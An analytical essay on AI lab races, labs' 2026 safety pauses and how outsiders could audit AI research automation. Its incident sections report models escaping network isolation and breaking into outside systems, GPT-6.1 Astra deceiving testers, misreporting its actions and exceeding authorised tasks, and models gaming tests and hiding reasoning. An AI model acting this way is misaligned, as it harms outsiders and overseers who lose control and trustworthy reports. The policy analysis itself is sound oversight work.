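A head start brings customers in most industries, but in AI research it also brings better tools for making the next product. Choi and colleagues, drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, warn that this feedback loop could let the leading lab pull further ahead until it dominates the market.

Whether a lead grows depends on how strong the research loop is. If two labs have the same fixed staff and chips, and one is three months ahead, the other gets each new tool three months later. In the simplest version of the loop, it therefore stays exactly three months behind, but faster progress widens the gap in efficiency. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a three-month lead makes the leader's algorithms 32% more efficient than the other lab's. If they become nine times as efficient every year, the leader's are 73% more efficient.

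A three-month lead is worth less each year if the loop's strength is below 1, as in the rough estimate of 0.6 for current models, and more each year if it is above 1. Extra revenue spent on chips lengthens the lead, and knowledge that spreads to rivals shortens it, whatever the loop's strength.

The prospect of a compounding lead affects labs' behaviour before any lead has compounded. In the two-lab race with adjustable safety, doubling the prize from 100 to 200 raises the risk from 6.7% to 11.1%. It also raises each lab's expected payoff from about 7 to 22, so the labs would welcome the change even though it puts outsiders at greater risk. A two-month safety review now delays a lab's next research assistant as well as its revenue. Labs can also give up safety for speed by handing research to agents before anyone understands the agents' work, and a lab with a rival close behind has the strongest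 reason to do so.

A large lead can instead let a lab use the amount of AI that is best for society and still win the race. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft thesis (Currie 2026), combines the race model from *Racing to the Precipice* with Charles Jones's work on growth and existential risk. In its main example, each unit of AI use adds 10% to growth and 1% to existential risk, and the loser of the race ends up 30% poorer than the winner. A leader who starts 3.6 units ahead can do this. With half that lead, it has to use about three and a half times as much AI to discourage its rival, and humanity's chance of survival falls from 67% to 25%.

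A compounding lead could make a close race more dangerous and then end it. A lab that expected to fall behind for good might take its biggest risks just before the race ended. The winner would then have room to be careful, but, like a lab with no competitors, it would have only weak reasons to protect outsiders, and it would have much more power over them.

No published model seems to derive all this from labs' own choices. Cunningham and colleagues list a lab's decision to automate its research as future work. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms choose between speed and safety, but the firms divide a given stock of resources. Choi and colleagues mention the feedback loop as one reason for a first mover's advantage but treat the size of that advantage as fixed.

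*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several labs whose improvements feed back into their own research and leak to one another. These leaks can make progress self-amplifying across the industry even when it wouldn't be at any lab alone. For example, suppose each improvement at either of two labs leads to another 0.6 times as large at the same lab and one 0.5 times as large at its rival. The total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so progress amplifies itself.

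Burtsev compares a few ways of organising the industry. When labs share little, the leader gradually pulls away. When they share a lot, the gains spread and the industry moves from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years instead of 6.1, even though he assumes that the sharing labs put in 20% less effort. These times depend on illustrative inputs and are not forecasts, but the comparison suggests that sharing makes it harder for one lab to dominate and can also leave everyone less time to adapt.

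However, Burtsev sets the labs' effort himself, so his model cannot show whether competition makes them automate sooner than they otherwise would. To show that, a model would have to let each lab decide how much research to automate, knowing that automation speeds up its next round of research, adds to the danger and is also available to its rival. It would also have to let AI make safety work cheaper, which might offset some of the pressure. Until someone builds such a model, the race models give good reason to expect labs to automate too early, but they cannot show by how much.

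## What have labs done when speed and safety conflicted?

The race models predict that a lab will cut safety work to stay ahead, and that it will usually lose by slowing down alone. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back AI models or training runs that they could have gone ahead with. If they made a real sacrifice to protect people who could not have paid or sued them, the race models are too pessimistic. Their decisions are still consistent with the race models if customers, courts or politicians gave them enough reason to hold back.

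Some of these delays kept a product from customers, while others slowed the lab's own research, where the feedback loop operates.

| When (2026) | What the lab held back | For how long | Did its AI research slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of its Mythos models | About four months | No sign of it |
| By August | OpenAI: part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Yes |
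| September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | Yes |
| October | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; a successor came out in November | Not because of this decision |
| November to January | Anthropic: initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Probably a little |

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out what safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. A model at the Critical level needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was about to finish. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

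OpenAI gave more detail eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but quantified only the computing power used by its automated monitors, which is roughly 20% of that used by the activity they watch. At that rate, a lab with a fixed supply of chips that monitored everything would have about a sixth less computing power for the work itself.

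These precautions did not prevent another escape on 20 September, when a model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation through a configuration error and reached the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The pauses are the best evidence against the race models, because they slowed the research itself while rivals carried on. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. It was already public that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and a second break-in could have brought lawsuits or new laws. OpenAI had restricted its research systems straight after the break-in and slowed work on Astra three days before Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 10 August, threatening Senate action if they did nothing. His letter therefore cannot have started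 the slowdown, though TechSpot wondered how much it had influenced it.

OpenAI's policy also left its leaders a choice. They can reject the recommendations of the internal group that advises them on safeguards. Since April 2025, the policy has also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it first confirms that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. So OpenAI's leaders chose to stop, but a purely selfish lab that feared another scandal might have stopped too.

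### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off.

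OpenAI gave up a month or two of sales of a better model when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It lost less than it might have because it already had plenty of new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

Commercial self-interest alone could explain the decision. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a danger first to the customer who runs it, and customers can stop paying. OpenAI also made the announcement a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The case shows that OpenAI will drop a product that fails its tests, which a lab in a more desperate race might not do. It provides little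 evidence of how OpenAI treats risks to people who aren't its customers.

Sam Altman has also ruled out listing OpenAI on the stock market in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" while safety concerns are so prominent, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). That delays access to a large source of capital, but a company in the news for break-ins might also get a better price for its shares by waiting.

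### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety team warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Dario Amodei was closing a funding round and rivals were preparing their own releases, but he ordered more tests. After almost a week, the tests showed that the model was less dangerous than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Bloomberg's account in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

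The delay a year later was much longer. Anthropic had its first Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against their use for hacking. From April it let selected organisations use Mythos Preview for cybersecurity work (Financial Express, *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*). In an October reply to a critic, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

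The cost is hard to find in Anthropic's accounts. Figures in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* imply that its revenue rose from less than $5 billion in the first quarter to more than $11 billion in the second, while the restriction was in force. Sales of Mythos might have raised revenue further, but Anthropic was already short of computing power and would have had to take some chips from other products to run it.

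Self-interest explains some of Anthropic's caution. A wave of attacks using Mythos would have hit the company's own business customers and invited lawsuits. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the US government, which had moved to restrict the company's government business after it opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's choices set it back substantially but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Still, most victims of such attacks would have had no connection to Anthropic, and four months is a long time in a race where leads last only several months. Self-interest explains this case less well than any other in which a lab held back a product.

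The restriction protected people from hackers who would have used Mythos, but it did nothing about the risks of automated research. While customers waited for access, the lab's research sped up because Anthropic's engineers were using Mythos Preview, the model behind their reported fourfold gain in productivity.

Amodei also listed a disadvantage that outsiders can check. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their looser filters to win customers. Those competitors answer to the same courts, so if they filter less for models of similar ability, Anthropic is probably giving the risk more weight than the law requires.

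### The cryptographic methods both labs withheld

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms.

Withholding the methods was right, and almost everyone who goes online benefits from it, but the labs gave up little. They still got public credit for the discovery, and neither has an obvious way to make money by publishing an attack. They rely on the same cryptography themselves, and both brought their own switch to newer standards forward to the first half of 2027. The government had an interest too. Three days earlier, according to The Record, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. Any competent lab would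 have withheld the methods. Security researchers routinely warn those affected before they publish, as the firms that found the PHP flaws did.

### The promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Investors valued the company at around $4 billion at the time, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 in February 2026, the same month it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. A pause would then have put almost a hundred times as much value at stake.

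Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks every lab should have to do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had made important decisions based on the old promise. He adds that Anthropic falls short of its own standard if it does less than it says the whole industry must do to be safe.

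The race models predict this sort of retreat, so it is poor evidence about Anthropic's motives. A lab that cared a great deal about outsiders might also decide that pausing while its rivals continued would not protect them. But the change weakens the hope that one lab's commitment could persuade its rivals to slow down, because Anthropic's commitment lasted less than two and a half years.

A lab can also act cautiously while weakening its promises. In the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it was keeping its first Mythos models from the public.

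### The threshold Anthropic crossed

The policy still contains a threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon reach the threshold but that none of its current models had done so. It also admitted that it had not always noticed past accelerations immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's pace on 5 November. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the findings with the policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

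On 10 November, Anthropic amended its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said that it had not observed enough acceleration from current ones. Either kind of evidence counts under the policy.

As Mowshowitz reads it, Version 3.0 did not require Anthropic to slow down. It calls for a risk report every three to six months and a published roadmap of safety work. It also gives the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to veto big advances in capability. Anthropic can change any of this at any time, and Mowshowitz calls the document a plan of action, not a set of commitments. The 2025 policy was stricter, because it required Anthropic to find a stopgap, such as weakening a model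 or postponing its release, if the model crossed a danger threshold before its safeguards were ready.

The admission itself was not a sacrifice, because Anthropic was nine days from its stock market debut and investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which may count as a sacrifice. He said the company was holding itself to a higher standard and not reacting to any specific incident, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

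Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, being six weeks behind means using methods that are about 12% less efficient. If they become nine times as efficient, the shortfall is about 22%. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and use the improvements in the training run that starts in January.

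Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company had also told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The blogger believes Anthropic did move something, because lying in a prospectus is legally risky. But the weights are among the company's most valuable property, so even a lab with no interest in anyone else's safety would want to protect them.

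Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors saw no cost in the delay, because MSCI was adding the company to its stock indexes at the close of trading, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

### Decisions that stay inside a lab

We know about these delays mainly because the labs announced them. A lab can publicise a review it carried out and say nothing about those it skipped, so a list of public sacrifices will make labs look more careful than they are. A lab may also quietly abandon a dangerous line of research and get no credit for it. Outsiders can't tell how many decisions of either kind go unreported.

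Incidents offer some evidence of how labs behave when they don't expect to be watched. OpenAI, for example, took four weeks to report the Medicare breach, and competition does little to excuse the delay. Calvin's complaints include a letter that Anthropic wrote to Congress about cases in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter. Amodei agrees that the company could have handled this better.

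Employees see more than the public does. On 24 November, after speaking to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Some of those people thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Their main technical worries were that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their tests and that models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

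According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases would not satisfy the employees who want training to stop, and they would not reduce the risks of automated research if the lab kept using the unreleased model for its own work.

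The Axios report's sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the report cannot establish how common these doubts are. But employees know things that their lab's announcements leave out, and those who own shares in the lab have a financial reason to keep quiet. The sources fear that profit will come first, but this is a prediction, and Axios did not document a decision in which it had already happened.

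### The case for staying at the frontier

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned promise to pause. According to The Next Web, the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

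Anthropic's prospectus supports part of the accusation, though the number of signatures does not prove it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as presenting a core business plan of "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

Anthropic has two arguments for building such models anyway. The older one is that safety researchers need them. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an Anthropic team that in 2023 was deliberately building a deceptive version of Claude to find out whether ordinary training would remove the deception. Such work requires a capable model, but not being the first to have the most capable one, or selling it.

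The second argument is what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". A lab that builds AI responsibly can publish its safety methods and attract the best staff, and rivals then copy its practices to compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading lab and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

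Whether this makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that the other labs together create a 10% risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's example reduces that by a fifth, to 8%, and its own models add 1%, for a total of 9%. The world is then safer with Anthropic, unless the extra competition raises the other labs' risk by more than an eighth. In the earlier race with adjustable safety, which also used invented figures, going from two labs to three raised each lab's risk by about 30%. An increase that large would bring the total here to about 11%, which is higher than the 10% without Anthropic.

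Some evidence suggests that good practices spread between labs. Anthropic promised in September to give independent evaluators access like that of its employees, and OpenAI then made the same promise, although Mowshowitz thinks that neither has fully kept it (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Weaker practices may spread as well. In April 2025, OpenAI made some of its safeguards conditional on its rivals' behaviour, and ten months later Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The timing does not prove that OpenAI's change caused Anthropic's, since the same competition could have led to both.

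The argument is weakest as a reason to be first. Calvin's list includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", but Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a lab that isn't leading. To justify leading, Anthropic would have to show that the extra influence outweighs the extra acceleration, and its evidence from job candidates measures neither. The lead is also valuable commercially. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down.

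Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe nobody could build it safely. Since February 2026, the company has had no binding rule about what evidence would make it stop, so the people who would lose most by stopping make that judgment.

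## Who could measure the cost without a stake in the answer?

Anthropic judges for itself when its research has become too dangerous to continue. A tax or a legal limit would have the same weakness if it relied on figures the labs supplied. In the earlier invented example, the $9.5 billion charge for a skipped review was based on a 0.1% chance of an accident. If the lab could persuade officials that the added risk was only 0.01%, the charge would fall to $0.95 billion, and the lab would pay it and skip the review.

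A lab can report a favorable number without lying. For example, Anthropic can put Claude's share of its code at 80% or at more than 90%, depending on whether it counts scripts and experiments. If a tax were based on that share, the company would prefer the lower figure. Someone outside the lab therefore has to choose the definition and see the records behind the number.

An outsider would need to know at least how much of the research AI does, how much it speeds up progress and whether people can still catch its mistakes. Setting a tax would also require an estimate of the harm in money, which is much harder to get.

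### What an outsider could count

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics, several of which serve more than one purpose, and suggest where to start.

| Purpose | What to track | Easiest starting points for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the research AI does | AI's scores on research tasks, alone and compared with people; how researchers spend their time; number of researchers; how the lab uses its compute; compute as a share of research spending | Number of researchers, use of compute, compute's share of spending |
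| How fast AI progresses, and whether safety research keeps up | Scores on safety tasks and on capability tasks; staff estimates of the speed-up, team by team; yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Test scores and staff surveys |
| How well people oversee the work | Whether monitoring catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; AI's part in major decisions; what agents may do without approval; faults in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert the research | AI's part in major decisions, researchers' time, what agents may do without approval |

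No single metric is enough. Compute's share of spending rises both when a lab replaces researchers with agents and when it buys more chips for a bigger training run. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. They would worry, for example, if AI took part in more of a lab's high-stakes decisions and its work contained more faults.

The danger of automating AI research depends on the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap because agents can work faster than people can check them, but it can also narrow it, since agents leave fuller records than people do and can free researchers to spend more time checking. The most direct way to measure the gap, though also the most laborious, is for a lab to label each piece of AI-written work with how closely a person reviewed it and later count how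 many pieces turned out to be faulty.

Labs would have to collect most of these figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues expect some labs to publish strong test results and leave out weak ones. They want governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals. Good candidates for confidential reporting include attempts by AI to subvert research and how labs divide their compute. Outside researchers can already estimate labs' headcount and compute use from public sources.

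The research-loop model by Cunningham and colleagues needs other figures that only labs have, such as how much additional research better models make possible and what share of the research budget goes to AI labour. Their rough threshold for self-sustaining acceleration was a share of at least half, so a regulator who saw the share rise from 10% to 40% would have some warning.

### Testing whether people understand the work

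Bodkin and colleagues object to Chan's list because a metric does not establish when to stop. They propose a comprehension audit, which a research team can fail. The people responsible for a piece of research have to explain it to an outsider, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

1. Auditors spend months inside the lab. They learn its systems and follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases.
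2. They select a contribution, such as a new training recipe, an added dataset or a finished experiment. They choose some at random and others because the work is important or the records suggest that nobody looked at it closely.
3. They study the contribution without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
4. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results answers questions for up to about 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers.
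5. The auditors grade the team with a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, according to what its members understood when they approved the work.

Each important aspect of the work must have at least one person who can explain it, but nobody has to know everything. The auditors do not ask why a neural network behaves as it does, since experts in the field often cannot say.

After a failure, the lab must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including systems meant only for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw earlier releases. The lab can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Managers may not punish the individuals who took part, because people who fear for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

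The auditors can check only a sample. If a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail and the auditors check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a lab had lost track of 25% of its research, 17 audits every three months would almost certainly reveal it. If only 5% of the work would fail an audit, the same 17 audits would have a 58% chance of finding a failure, so the auditors would need to know which work to check. One badly understood change to a training run could be enough to cause an accident, and a sample of this size could easily miss it.

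There is some evidence that people are paying less attention. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues analysed tens of thousands of code changes a quarter in open-source AI projects and found that reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% between early 2024 and mid-2026 for changes with traces of AI use. They fell by 54% for other changes, so AI authorship doesn't fully explain the decline, although some of those changes probably involved AI that left no trace. The decline might also reflect better code rather than less attention.

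No lab has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which a lab would respond to the findings but would not have to stop any work. Passing would not mean the work is safe, since a team can understand a dangerous project well.

### From automation to money

None of these measurements is in dollars. Suppose a lab's agents go from doing a quarter of its research to doing half. If this raises the chance of a $10 trillion accident by 0.001 percentage points, the expected harm is $100 million, and if it raises the chance by 0.1 points, the expected harm is $10 billion. These figures are invented, but a regulator with all 14 metrics and a full set of audit reports might not be able to tell the two cases apart.

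In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early even to talk about verifying labs' safety claims. She says nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Labs' scores on alignment tests may only show that training has taught the models to pass them. The labs' claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, so she wants outside investigators to spend their time producing evidence.

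She is right about catastrophes, but for smaller incidents, such as the Medicare breach, an auditor could add up the bills. Setting a limit also takes less information than setting a tax. Without knowing what an accident would cost, a government could still require a lab to stop when its staff no longer understand its training runs.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in 2026 is the best case so far of an outsider measuring AI research automation. Anthropic had set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before reaching it, the company planned to protect its models better against theft and monitor its own development work more closely. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic reported in August that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR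 to examine that claim.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers worked on the assessment. According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz reprints, they received scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, spending on agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The interviews covered only agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to hand over relevant information.

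In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

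Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he wrote in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted that revealing what drives the acceleration "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

This is a good reason for secrecy, because a published recipe for faster research would increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But a lab that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. The public cannot tell which motive explains a particular redaction, but someone allowed to read the redacted text in confidence could. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that Congress ask for the full report. The confidential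 reporting that Chan and colleagues recommend would give officials similar information routinely, without a subpoena.

METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly acknowledged a large speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below 2 and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

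The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, which the company had privately thought more likely to be too high than too low. But the statement left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was close to a threshold with consequences for the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR had found that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk.

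None of this would have become public if Anthropic had refused to give METR access. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. McCandlish had already promised an analysis of where the company stood, so METR may have influenced the timing of the announcement more than its substance.

### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic's terms for evaluators have become more generous. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing. But Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

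A few days later Anthropic announced a new arrangement, separate from the 11-week assessment. Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic has given up its veto over their findings and can demand only narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

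Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Mother Jones considers it far short of the independence required of bank examiners. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by Anthropic's choice.

Money is less of a problem in METR's case. Donors fund it, and it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations. METR announced that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But labs give it free use of their models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the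 financial criteria. The operational one is harder, because it is hard to see how anyone could evaluate a lab's secret research without depending on the lab for access, unless the law required the lab to provide it.

METR does not seem to have been lenient with the labs it evaluates. It published an unflattering review of Anthropic's risk report two weeks before the company's stock market debut. In October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research reported finding several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. But labs that choose their evaluators can choose more lenient ones next time. There are also only a few leading labs, so an evaluator would lose much of its work if one of them stopped using it.

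Cotra proposes guarding against friendly evaluators by publishing the evidence, so that other scientists can judge whether an investigation was any good. But Anthropic redacted the evidence that mattered most, so other scientists can't check it.

Evaluators could also be biased towards alarm. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world dominated by nonprofits that mainly fear extinction, and such groups might see danger too readily. That world also has close ties to the labs. Cotra, for example, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. However, METR's finding of rapid acceleration does not seem to reflect a prior belief, since its team had not expected to find much, according to Mowshowitz.

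### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the comprehension audit proposal, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want governments to license private regulators and require labs to use them. The government would set the required results, and licensed firms would compete to find good ways of checking that labs achieved them. Government staff might struggle to keep up with methods that change every few months, while a specialist firm could pay enough to hire people who understand them. The government could withdraw the licence of any firm that let its clients cheat.

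Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes a similar system of what it calls independent verification organisations. A 2025 California bill proposed a version in which developers could volunteer for certification in return for some protection against lawsuits.

A licence deters gross negligence better than it deters leniency. If the lab can choose among several licensed firms, each firm has a reason to be slightly more lenient than its competitors. The government would notice only if it could check the results itself, and it turned to private firms because it lacked the expertise to do that.

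Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic has called for the government to mandate evaluators with employee-like access. The confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without a licence requirement, new evaluators could start work quickly, which is useful while so few exist, but nobody would have the power to disqualify a bad one.

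### An experiment with pollution auditors

Economists have tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator on 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

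- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations.

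The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it cannot show how much each would achieve alone. It does show that auditors who had been reporting false numbers could report much more honestly when their incentives changed. The false readings just below the limit bring to mind Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", but that is a single case, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic falsified a figure.

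Legislators could fund auditors through a levy on every lab, so that no auditor's income depended on pleasing a particular client. This would change little for METR, which already refuses labs' money. It would matter more for commercial auditors, which a larger auditing system would probably need.

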